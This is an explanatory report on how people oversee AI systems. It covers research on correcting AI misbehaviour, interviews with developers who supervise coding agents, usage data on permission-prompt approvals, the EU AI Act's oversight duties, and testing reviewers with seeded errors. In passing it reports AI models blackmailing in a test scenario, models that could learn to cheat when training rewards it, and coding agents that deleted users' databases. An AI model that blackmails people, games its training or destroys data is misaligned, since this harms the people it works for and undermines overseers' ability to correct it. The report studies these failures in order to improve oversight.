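Thousands of examples of good behaviour had only a modest effect when the answers didn't explain the reasons for it. The advice examples worked about as well as the larger set of dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI was only talking to a person who faced the dilemma. The first attempt also shows the problem with flawed ratings. When the researchers selected examples using Anthropic's model for predicting people's preferences, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They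 believe the model was a poor judge of good behaviour in such situations.

The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment, which mattered more because it tested whether the improvement extended beyond the dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on measures outside the training. Anthropic had trained an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore hide a fault, because the model stops failing the test while much of the cause remains.

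Other corrections also carried over. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material was written for the blackmail test. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they mostly tested small and mid-sized models, that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

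Anthropic's later assessment is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which only some kinds of training carried over. But it suggests that those successes are not yet typical and that developers can't assume a correction will work outside the cases used to test it.

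The same caution applies to automated repairs. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy, and improved the scores on the targeted benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. This could make corrections much faster, but the higher scores may not mean the failures were fixed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did very well on the test its training had targeted.

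### Changing the model's internals

Researchers can also try to change a model directly, by altering the numbers it learned in training or the activations it computes as it runs. This could be more precise than further training if they knew which numbers caused a fault. But the same parts of a model often contribute to many abilities, so a change that removes one fault may create others. Researchers therefore have to test the model's other abilities as well as the one they meant to correct.

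One way around this is to build the model so that its parts are easier to separate. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a training method that confines dual-use knowledge, which people can use for good or harm, to particular modules. Developers can then switch a module off to remove the knowledge, or leave it on for users they trust. They have to decide before training which knowledge to confine, so the method suits dangers they can foresee. It wouldn't have helped Lemkin, whose agent needed to know how to delete data and used that knowledge on the wrong database.

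## How do people use these tools in everyday work?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and the tools, and often the time limit. At work, overseers make many of these choices themselves, and oversight competes for time with their other work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. Sixteen of them used agents at least several times a week.

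The researchers worked for Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, because confidentiality agreements made people at other companies reluctant to talk. The five developers from elsewhere described similar experiences, but the findings may still reflect Microsoft's habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe older agents than developers use now.

### Most of the effort comes before and after

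Developers described four ways they oversee AI agents. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then plan the task with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces or writing the most important lines of code themselves. They can monitor the agent as it works, and they review the result.

Some people spent a lot of time setting limits on their agents, while others kept the default settings. Many cared more about planning, because an agent left to itself makes inconsistent choices. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" that an agent could make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project.

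When planning, it can be hard to judge how much detail an agent needs. One developer compared it to describing a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write a program for exactly that trip when the developer wanted a general one with an adjustable stop length.

Developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little because they assigned small tasks, which finish quickly and are easy to check afterwards. Developers who did spot a problem midway found it hard to correct the agent. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

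How strictly developers reviewed the agent's code depended on what it was for. One approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Strict review is slow because the developer didn't write the code. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Every correction also requires another review, since the agent may have changed something else at the same time.

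### Four shortcuts

To save time, the developers relied on four assumptions when reviewing an agent's work:

- The agent did what its plan said it would do.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the output or the agent's summary will reveal any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. This is fair, but earlier experiments found serious errors that the shortcuts would miss, even when the process looked reasonable (the Magentic-UI studies) or the tests passed (*Looks Fine to Me*). One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That would be hard to guarantee, because whoever wrote the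 tests would have to foresee every way the code could go wrong.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because that is where developers are least able to notice its mistakes. One participant released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Comparing agents offers some protection, but Shi and colleagues found that two AI models tended to fail on the same items.

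The interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through, because the developers could only describe the errors they knew about.

### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

Anthropic's usage data, which cover many more people, show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python code to run allows almost any action. Between a quarter and nearly half of active users had a rule this broad, depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

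Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. Its experiment with 1,053 testers supports this, as does other evidence of approval fatigue. But we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether people are paying attention, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, an overseer who stops exactly the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts.

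A 39% rejection rate doesn't prove careful checking either. People can reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer a different approach, and Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to add a preference. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't started work yet. Plans are usually in plain English, so users can have an opinion about them without understanding the commands that will carry them out.

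The two rates also count different things. A task may have one plan but dozens of prompts, so a user has many more chances to refuse a command:

chance of refusing at least one command = 1 − 0.97ⁿ, where n is the number of prompts

With 16 prompts, the chance of at least one refusal is about 39%, the same as the chance of rejecting a single plan. With 50 prompts, it is about 78%. This assumes that refusals are independent, but in practice they probably cluster in a few troubled sessions. Still, users may object to an agent's actions during a task about as often as to its plan.

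The gap does show that people readily say no to an agent when it asks about something they have a view on. Agent developers therefore have good reason to ask for people's judgement at the planning stage. Their judgement can supplement checks on the agent's actions but not replace them.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's oversight changes as they gain experience with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

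Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which produce more problems. They may have been more willing to delegate from the start, too, since they were such enthusiastic users. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

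More interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which fits the developers' habit of treating a long run as a warning sign. Others interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If the 32% applies equally to experienced users, they supplied information or a correction in about 3% of turns. The data don't show how many turns needed either.

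Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of cases, it was offering a choice between approaches. These questions save the user from having to watch, but they depend on the agent recognising that it is unsure, so a silent defect that it writes confidently would not prompt one. Anthropic admits that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

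The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which included writing a compiler and finding unknown security flaws. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample. Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the systems around the agent. Anthropic also couldn't see whether people at these companies reviewed the work later.

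### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Software developers usually oversee agents that work for them, while other overseers review conversations between an AI and someone else. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors who did this for three months on a university statistics course, where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour and write feedback on how the assistant should have responded.

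The workload was manageable, partly because tutors could skip most of the material. At five conversations per tutor per week, they had 480 reviews to do over 12 weeks, while the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students. The tutors still found the task repetitive and pointless, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They didn't know whether their feedback changed anything, and they felt cut off from the students, who were the reason they had become tutors. They mentioned the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

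In week nine, the researchers introduced five new features and a change to the assistant itself, all at once:

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose conversations by features such as length | Valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Let them post a conversation for other tutors to discuss | Valued the sense of community |
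| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own reviews | Wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Let them set a conversation aside | Hardly discussed it, though one used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let them write to the student | Used it to correct problems directly, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant | Applied the tutors' feedback, for example by making its hints less revealing | Wanted their feedback to keep changing it |

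The filter and peer sharing worked best. Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private channels, so the peer-sharing feature also gave them a proper place to do it.

Even with the new interface, tutors weren't convinced that their work mattered, because most of it had no visible effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it change what students saw, and the team used the feedback only once, for the new instructions. The precaution was sensible, but it left the tutors with very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

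Tutors also couldn't learn from the interface what counted as good behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. Until then, each reviewer applies a personal standard, and nobody can calculate a catch rate because there is no agreed list of errors.

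The study had no comparison group, and tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found, so it can't show that more satisfied overseers catch more errors. But the tutors became bored within weeks even though the task was light, and bored overseers are likely to lose the self-control that Sterz and colleagues consider essential. The problem may not be limited to teaching. Faas and colleagues cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of AI in radiation oncology, where workers' experience also got worse, especially their sense of mastery and autonomy.

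### More output than anyone can read

The tutors could leave most conversations unread because an AI tutor's mistakes are seldom dangerous, but employees who direct many agents may have to leave most of the work unread even when the stakes are high. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, using employment records, usage data, surveys and interviews. They found that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. As 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article about the study, notes, this counts only agents that employees direct, not those that run entirely by themselves.

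The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
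| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer couldn't read everything their agents write in a week, even by reading for all 168 hours. Reading for ten hours a week would cover about 2% of it. This estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for ordinary prose but much too fast for checking code. Much of what agents write may not need a reader, such as notes on steps that led nowhere, but it is hard to know which 2% to read.

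Agents don't help much with that choice. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial things as urgently as important ones, like a child who says "it's an emergency" when they need a juice box opened. Another employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Agents spent 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, so Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. Hochstein objects that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent isn't a safety problem, since it can't do any damage. The danger is that people will answer faster and less carefully to keep their agents working.

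Employees have responded by building tools to manage the agents. The share of their Claude sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. Some employees set up one agent to review another's output or to sort other agents' requests by importance. Others wrote performance reviews of their agents. These tools let one person supervise far more work, but they have the same weaknesses as other AI checkers.

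So far, the heavier use of agents hasn't led to an obvious decline in code quality. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers now submit 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025, and that the company deletes or reverses agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The reversal rate doesn't include silent defects that nobody has discovered yet. Even if the rate stays the same, five times as many changes means about five times as many reversals. The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and it notes that adoption wasn't random.

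### Is Anthropic typical?

Anthropic is an unusual employer. It makes the agents and has reorganised its work around them, and one employee told the researchers of "eternal pressure" to "use Claude for everything". Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic's experience could be an early indicator of what will happen at other companies, but they are describing their own employer's product. The six-to-one ratio and the 424 hours are probably much higher than most organisations would find today.

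Some of this pattern also appears in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. As Anthropic's customers, these companies too are likely to be keener on AI than most.

The limit on reading applies at every company, however, because it depends on how fast people can read. At 250 words a minute, someone who can spare five hours a week can read 75,000 words. Anthropic's marketing staff, who have the least to read of the four groups, already receive more than twice that.

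## How can anyone show that oversight works, as laws now require?

Appointing someone to oversee an AI system doesn't show whether that person has time to read its output or catches any of its errors, and it isn't enough to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

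### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider, which is the company that develops the system, has to supply it in a form that lets an overseer do five things:

- Understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
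- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build the necessary features into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and notify the provider and the authorities.

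For a tool that ranks job applicants, the provider would build in a way to override a ranking and would explain where the tool is unreliable. The employer would train a recruiter and give them the authority to overrule the tool. These duties cover knowledge and power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Neither article deals directly with incentives. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have every listed ability and still approve the rankings without checking them.

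The law is also vague about how much oversight is enough. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors and describes no test. The duty on automation bias is particularly weak, because it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the problem. Wrong advice misled doctors in Pakistan even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

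Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. But if lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, all areas where a false match could do great harm.

### When the duties begin

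Nobody has to comply with either article yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, according to the EEAS's official announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

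The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that will check compliance. It does not change the wording of Article 14.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the tool's design didn't change significantly.

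The amendments also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough; they only have to take measures that support their learning. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign trained overseers once the rules apply. A coding agent like the one that deleted Grigorev's database would probably not count as high-risk in ordinary use, because the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose.

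### A signature is not a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against this reasoning in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The document offers practical guidance, not legal interpretation. It argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the system's output mainly because it came from a machine. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is deciding alone and to design their oversight accordingly.

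From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers formally oversaw every case and had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

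### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. People mostly cannot do the checking that the rules assign to them. But because the rules assume they can, an agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and use an unreliable or controversial algorithm that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

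Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because management valued volume over accuracy.

The reviewer may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The Uber operator fits this description because she faced criminal liability after the company had removed the other checks that might have prevented the crash.

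Elish's argument holds even when the overseer is at fault. The Uber operator was watching television, but if an investigation only blames her, the company has little reason to change the conditions that made her inattention so dangerous. The EDPS recommends asking why the system left an operator with more alerts than they could handle, rather than why the operator missed one.

Lawmakers could answer Green by demanding proof that oversight works. Green's own proposal would similarly require agencies to produce evidence for their oversight arrangements and win public approval before using an algorithm. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. An agency that had to show that its reviewers catch errors could no longer justify a bad algorithm by pointing to reviewers who miss them.

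This answer works only where the objection to a system is that it makes mistakes. Some systems would be objectionable even if a reviewer corrected every error. The EDPS thinks organisations should reject some of these outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. Review can also come too late. If a system wrongly identifies someone as a suspect, the police may arrest and search them before anyone corrects the match.

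### Can overseers stop an AI from discriminating?

The AI Act relies on overseers to protect people's fundamental rights as well as their safety. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers can do this. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

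First, 528 other people played applicants. They did five minutes of addition to represent a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" version did not. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, unaided or with one of these models. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

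The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals working without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Those who used the fair AI didn't favour women, but their bias against Italians was no smaller. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians, and they followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's.

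The AI's grades influenced the professionals only weakly. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. The generic AI alone would have applied its bias every time, so the professionals probably reduced that bias, but they didn't remove it, even though they knew what to look for.

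The researchers' pay scheme may have contributed, because professionals earned more for choosing good performers but nothing extra for being fair, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately. These incentives may be realistic. In later interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and they weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

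EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that individual overseers aren't enough. It recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment supports the first recommendation, because the bias appeared only when the researchers analysed thousands of choices between pairs of applicants.

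### Checklists or tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14. One is for an auditor to use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer who catches no errors could pass. Some companies offer even less evidence. According to the privacy association IAPP, teams that need to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

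Alternatively, the organisation could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect errors, step in when they should and correctly override bad decisions. This test is far more convincing, but it costs more and requires people who know how to run it. The results may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after a software update or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only then would miss an organisation whose paperwork is perfect but whose overseers catch no errors. It would be safer to require a test wherever a missed error could do serious harm, even if the checklist result is good.

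They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best possible thing. Small businesses, meanwhile, may avoid useful AI because they can't tell what the law requires. Standards bodies are still working on such standards, and the postponement gives them more time. The EDPS wants the standards to include common measures of how well overseers perform.

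### Why approval rates reveal so little

Most organisations already have one number, the share of requests that their overseers approve. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. The approval rate can't distinguish an excellent reviewer from a useless one:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
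| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 10 of 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Refuses only safe requests | 0 of 10 | 300 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% |

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would fit either of the table's middle rows. The approval rates of the best and worst reviewers in the table differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The same problem affects figures on how often people agree with an AI. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites this figure as a reason to question whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. They may not have been, but if VioGén were wrong in 5% of cases, officers who overruled it in exactly those cases would also agree with it 95% of the time. Officers who overruled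 it in a random 5% of cases would have the same agreement rate, but would catch only one error in 20.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching how reviewers' behaviour changes over time. If reviewers approve as much as before but spend less time on each request, or stop taking longer over complicated ones, they may have stopped paying attention. These signs are easy to collect and useful as warnings. But reviewers also get faster as they become more skilled, so an organisation still has to find out how many errors they catch.

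### Testing with seeded errors

Nobody knows how many real errors the overseer missed. A tester can instead insert a known number of errors, called seeded errors, and calculate the catch rate by dividing the number the overseer stops by the number inserted.

Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already use a version of this method. Software called Threat Image Projection adds realistic images of forbidden items to their screens at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows them whether they caught each one. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee AI agents. If an overseer misses too many planted errors, the employer could give them a break, different work or more training.

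A useful test needs errors that resemble the dangerous ones in real work, and past incidents are a good source. Whoever runs the test mixes these errors into ordinary requests and makes sure that a missed one can't do damage. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the dangerous commands never ran. Whoever runs the test should also follow each case to the end, because an overseer may notice a problem but fail to prevent it if they can't find the stop button.

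A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate (the share of safe requests that the overseer stops), because an overseer who refuses every request catches every dangerous one. If the two rates are equal, the overseer can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones. To measure false alarms, someone has to review a sample of the refusals and judge which were justified.

When neither reviewer is better on both measures, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of dangerous requests and stops 2% of safe ones, while another catches 80% and stops 30%. In the 10,000 requests above, the second reviewer would catch two more dangerous requests and raise about 2,800 more false alarms. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, that adds about 233 hours of work. The extra work would be worthwhile if each additional catch prevented a death, but not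 if it prevented a typing error.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

An overseer who catches ten seeded errors out of ten may just have been lucky. If their true catch rate is 80%, they will manage this about 11% of the time. To show that a catch rate is above 95%, a tester has to make luck an unlikely explanation. Someone who catches exactly 95% of errors will catch *n* in a row with this probability:

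P(no misses in *n* errors) = 0.95ⁿ

After 58 errors, this probability is 5.1%, and after 59 it is 4.9%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, which accepts a 5% risk of being fooled, the overseer therefore has to catch 59 seeded errors without a miss. If they miss one or two, the test has to be longer:

| Catch rate to show | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
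| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the length of the test in advance, because someone who keeps adding errors until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of being fooled.

Even good overseers will often fail this test. Someone with a true catch rate of 97% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 errors, and someone with a rate of 99% has a 55% chance. Failing therefore doesn't prove that an overseer's rate is below 95%. For many purposes, an estimate is more useful than a pass mark. If an overseer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, their true rate is probably between about 67% and 89%, which is precise enough for an employer to conclude that it needs another safeguard.

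If an overseer handles 200 requests a day and one of them is a seeded error, collecting 59 results takes about 12 working weeks. A tester could insert more errors to finish sooner, but people are more alert when errors are common. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, even one seeded error in 200 makes dangerous requests six times as frequent. The measured catch rate may then be higher than the overseer's usual one.

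An employer with 59 overseers could test each of them once and have a result within a day. The result would be an average for the group, so a few careless people could go unnoticed. It would still show whether the arrangement as a whole works, which is what a regulator mainly needs to know.

### What a good score can hide

The result applies only to errors like those in the test. An overseer might stop 59 obviously destructive commands and still approve, as Grigorev did, one that is dangerous only because a file changed an hour earlier. An organisation that worries about both kinds of error has to test them separately, with enough examples of each. A company could also choose easy errors to get a high score, which is a good reason to have outsiders design the test. The EDPS recommends regular external audits.

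Seeded errors don't work well when people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A tester can avoid part of this problem by measuring a pattern across decisions. For example, an employer could give its recruiters pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and compare how often they choose the man and the woman. This would reveal a gender bias without anyone having to decide who deserved each job.

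Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge people's performance. An overseer who fears punishment for missing a seeded error has good reason to refuse anything slightly odd. Overseers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors and check other cases less carefully. Reporting results for the whole group might reduce the fear of punishment, and varying the seeded errors would help make them harder to recognise.

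### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

If a test shows that overseers miss too much, the organisation has to change how they work. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that might help. They cite earlier research for most and mark a few as new proposals, but report no trials of their own. The evidence for the main measures is uneven.

Feedback on missed errors has produced some of the most encouraging results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after learning how their first solutions had performed, although practice may explain some of the gain. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Seeded errors provide this kind of feedback, so an organisation that uses them to measure oversight may also improve it.

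Asking people to make fewer, more important decisions is a sensible response to approval fatigue. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, or ask only before actions that exceed agreed limits. Anthropic's testers were less likely to block dangerous commands that came late in a session, which suggests that shorter runs of prompts would help, but Anthropic didn't test whether people who see fewer prompts catch more. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, sending people only the least certain sentences raised overall accuracy slightly. However, people can't catch errors in decisions that aren't sent to them, so the rule for selecting decisions also determines which errors go unseen.

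Deliberate pauses are meant to make people think before they approve. The software might wait before showing its answer, or ask the overseer what evidence would change their mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users might switch such features off. A pause alone also does little. Every permission prompt makes the agent wait for a person, yet Anthropic's testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. A question that the overseer can't answer without looking at the work would probably do more than a delay, but this is a guess that needs testing on people who oversee agents.

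Overseers can also record their own view before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, but far from completely. In the coin-flip trial, most analysts who had already taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed. The researchers didn't assign people to take a side first, so the trial can't show how much this helped.

Recording a first answer also shows what the AI changed. The study of ear diseases could therefore count both the errors that doctors corrected and the correct diagnoses that they abandoned. An organisation that kept such records could see whether its overseers were giving up good answers. But forming an independent view often means doing the work, which uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save. An employer could instead ask for a first answer on only a random sample of cases.

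Older evidence supports rotating people between overseeing a task and doing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people using a flight simulator got better at noticing failures of an automated system after briefly doing its task by hand. Rotation might have the same effect with AI agents, but overseeing a coding agent is very different from using a flight simulator. Rotation also has a drawback in jobs where the overseer needs to know what has happened so far. Someone who takes over a long agent session would need time to catch up, like Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early for their shifts.

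The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI, though a reasonable idea, preserves the skills overseers need. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations fell anyway. The study didn't test practice as a remedy, but if AI caused the drop, working without it some of the time wasn't enough to prevent it.

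A second reviewer can help if the two people judge separately. The EDPS distinguishes between one person checking another's decision and both deciding without knowing what the other thinks. Suppose each reviewer alone catches 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. But if the second reviewer relaxes after seeing a colleague's approval and catches only 20% of what the first one missed, together they catch 68%. Article 14's rule for biometric matches requires separate confirmation, which is the better arrangement.

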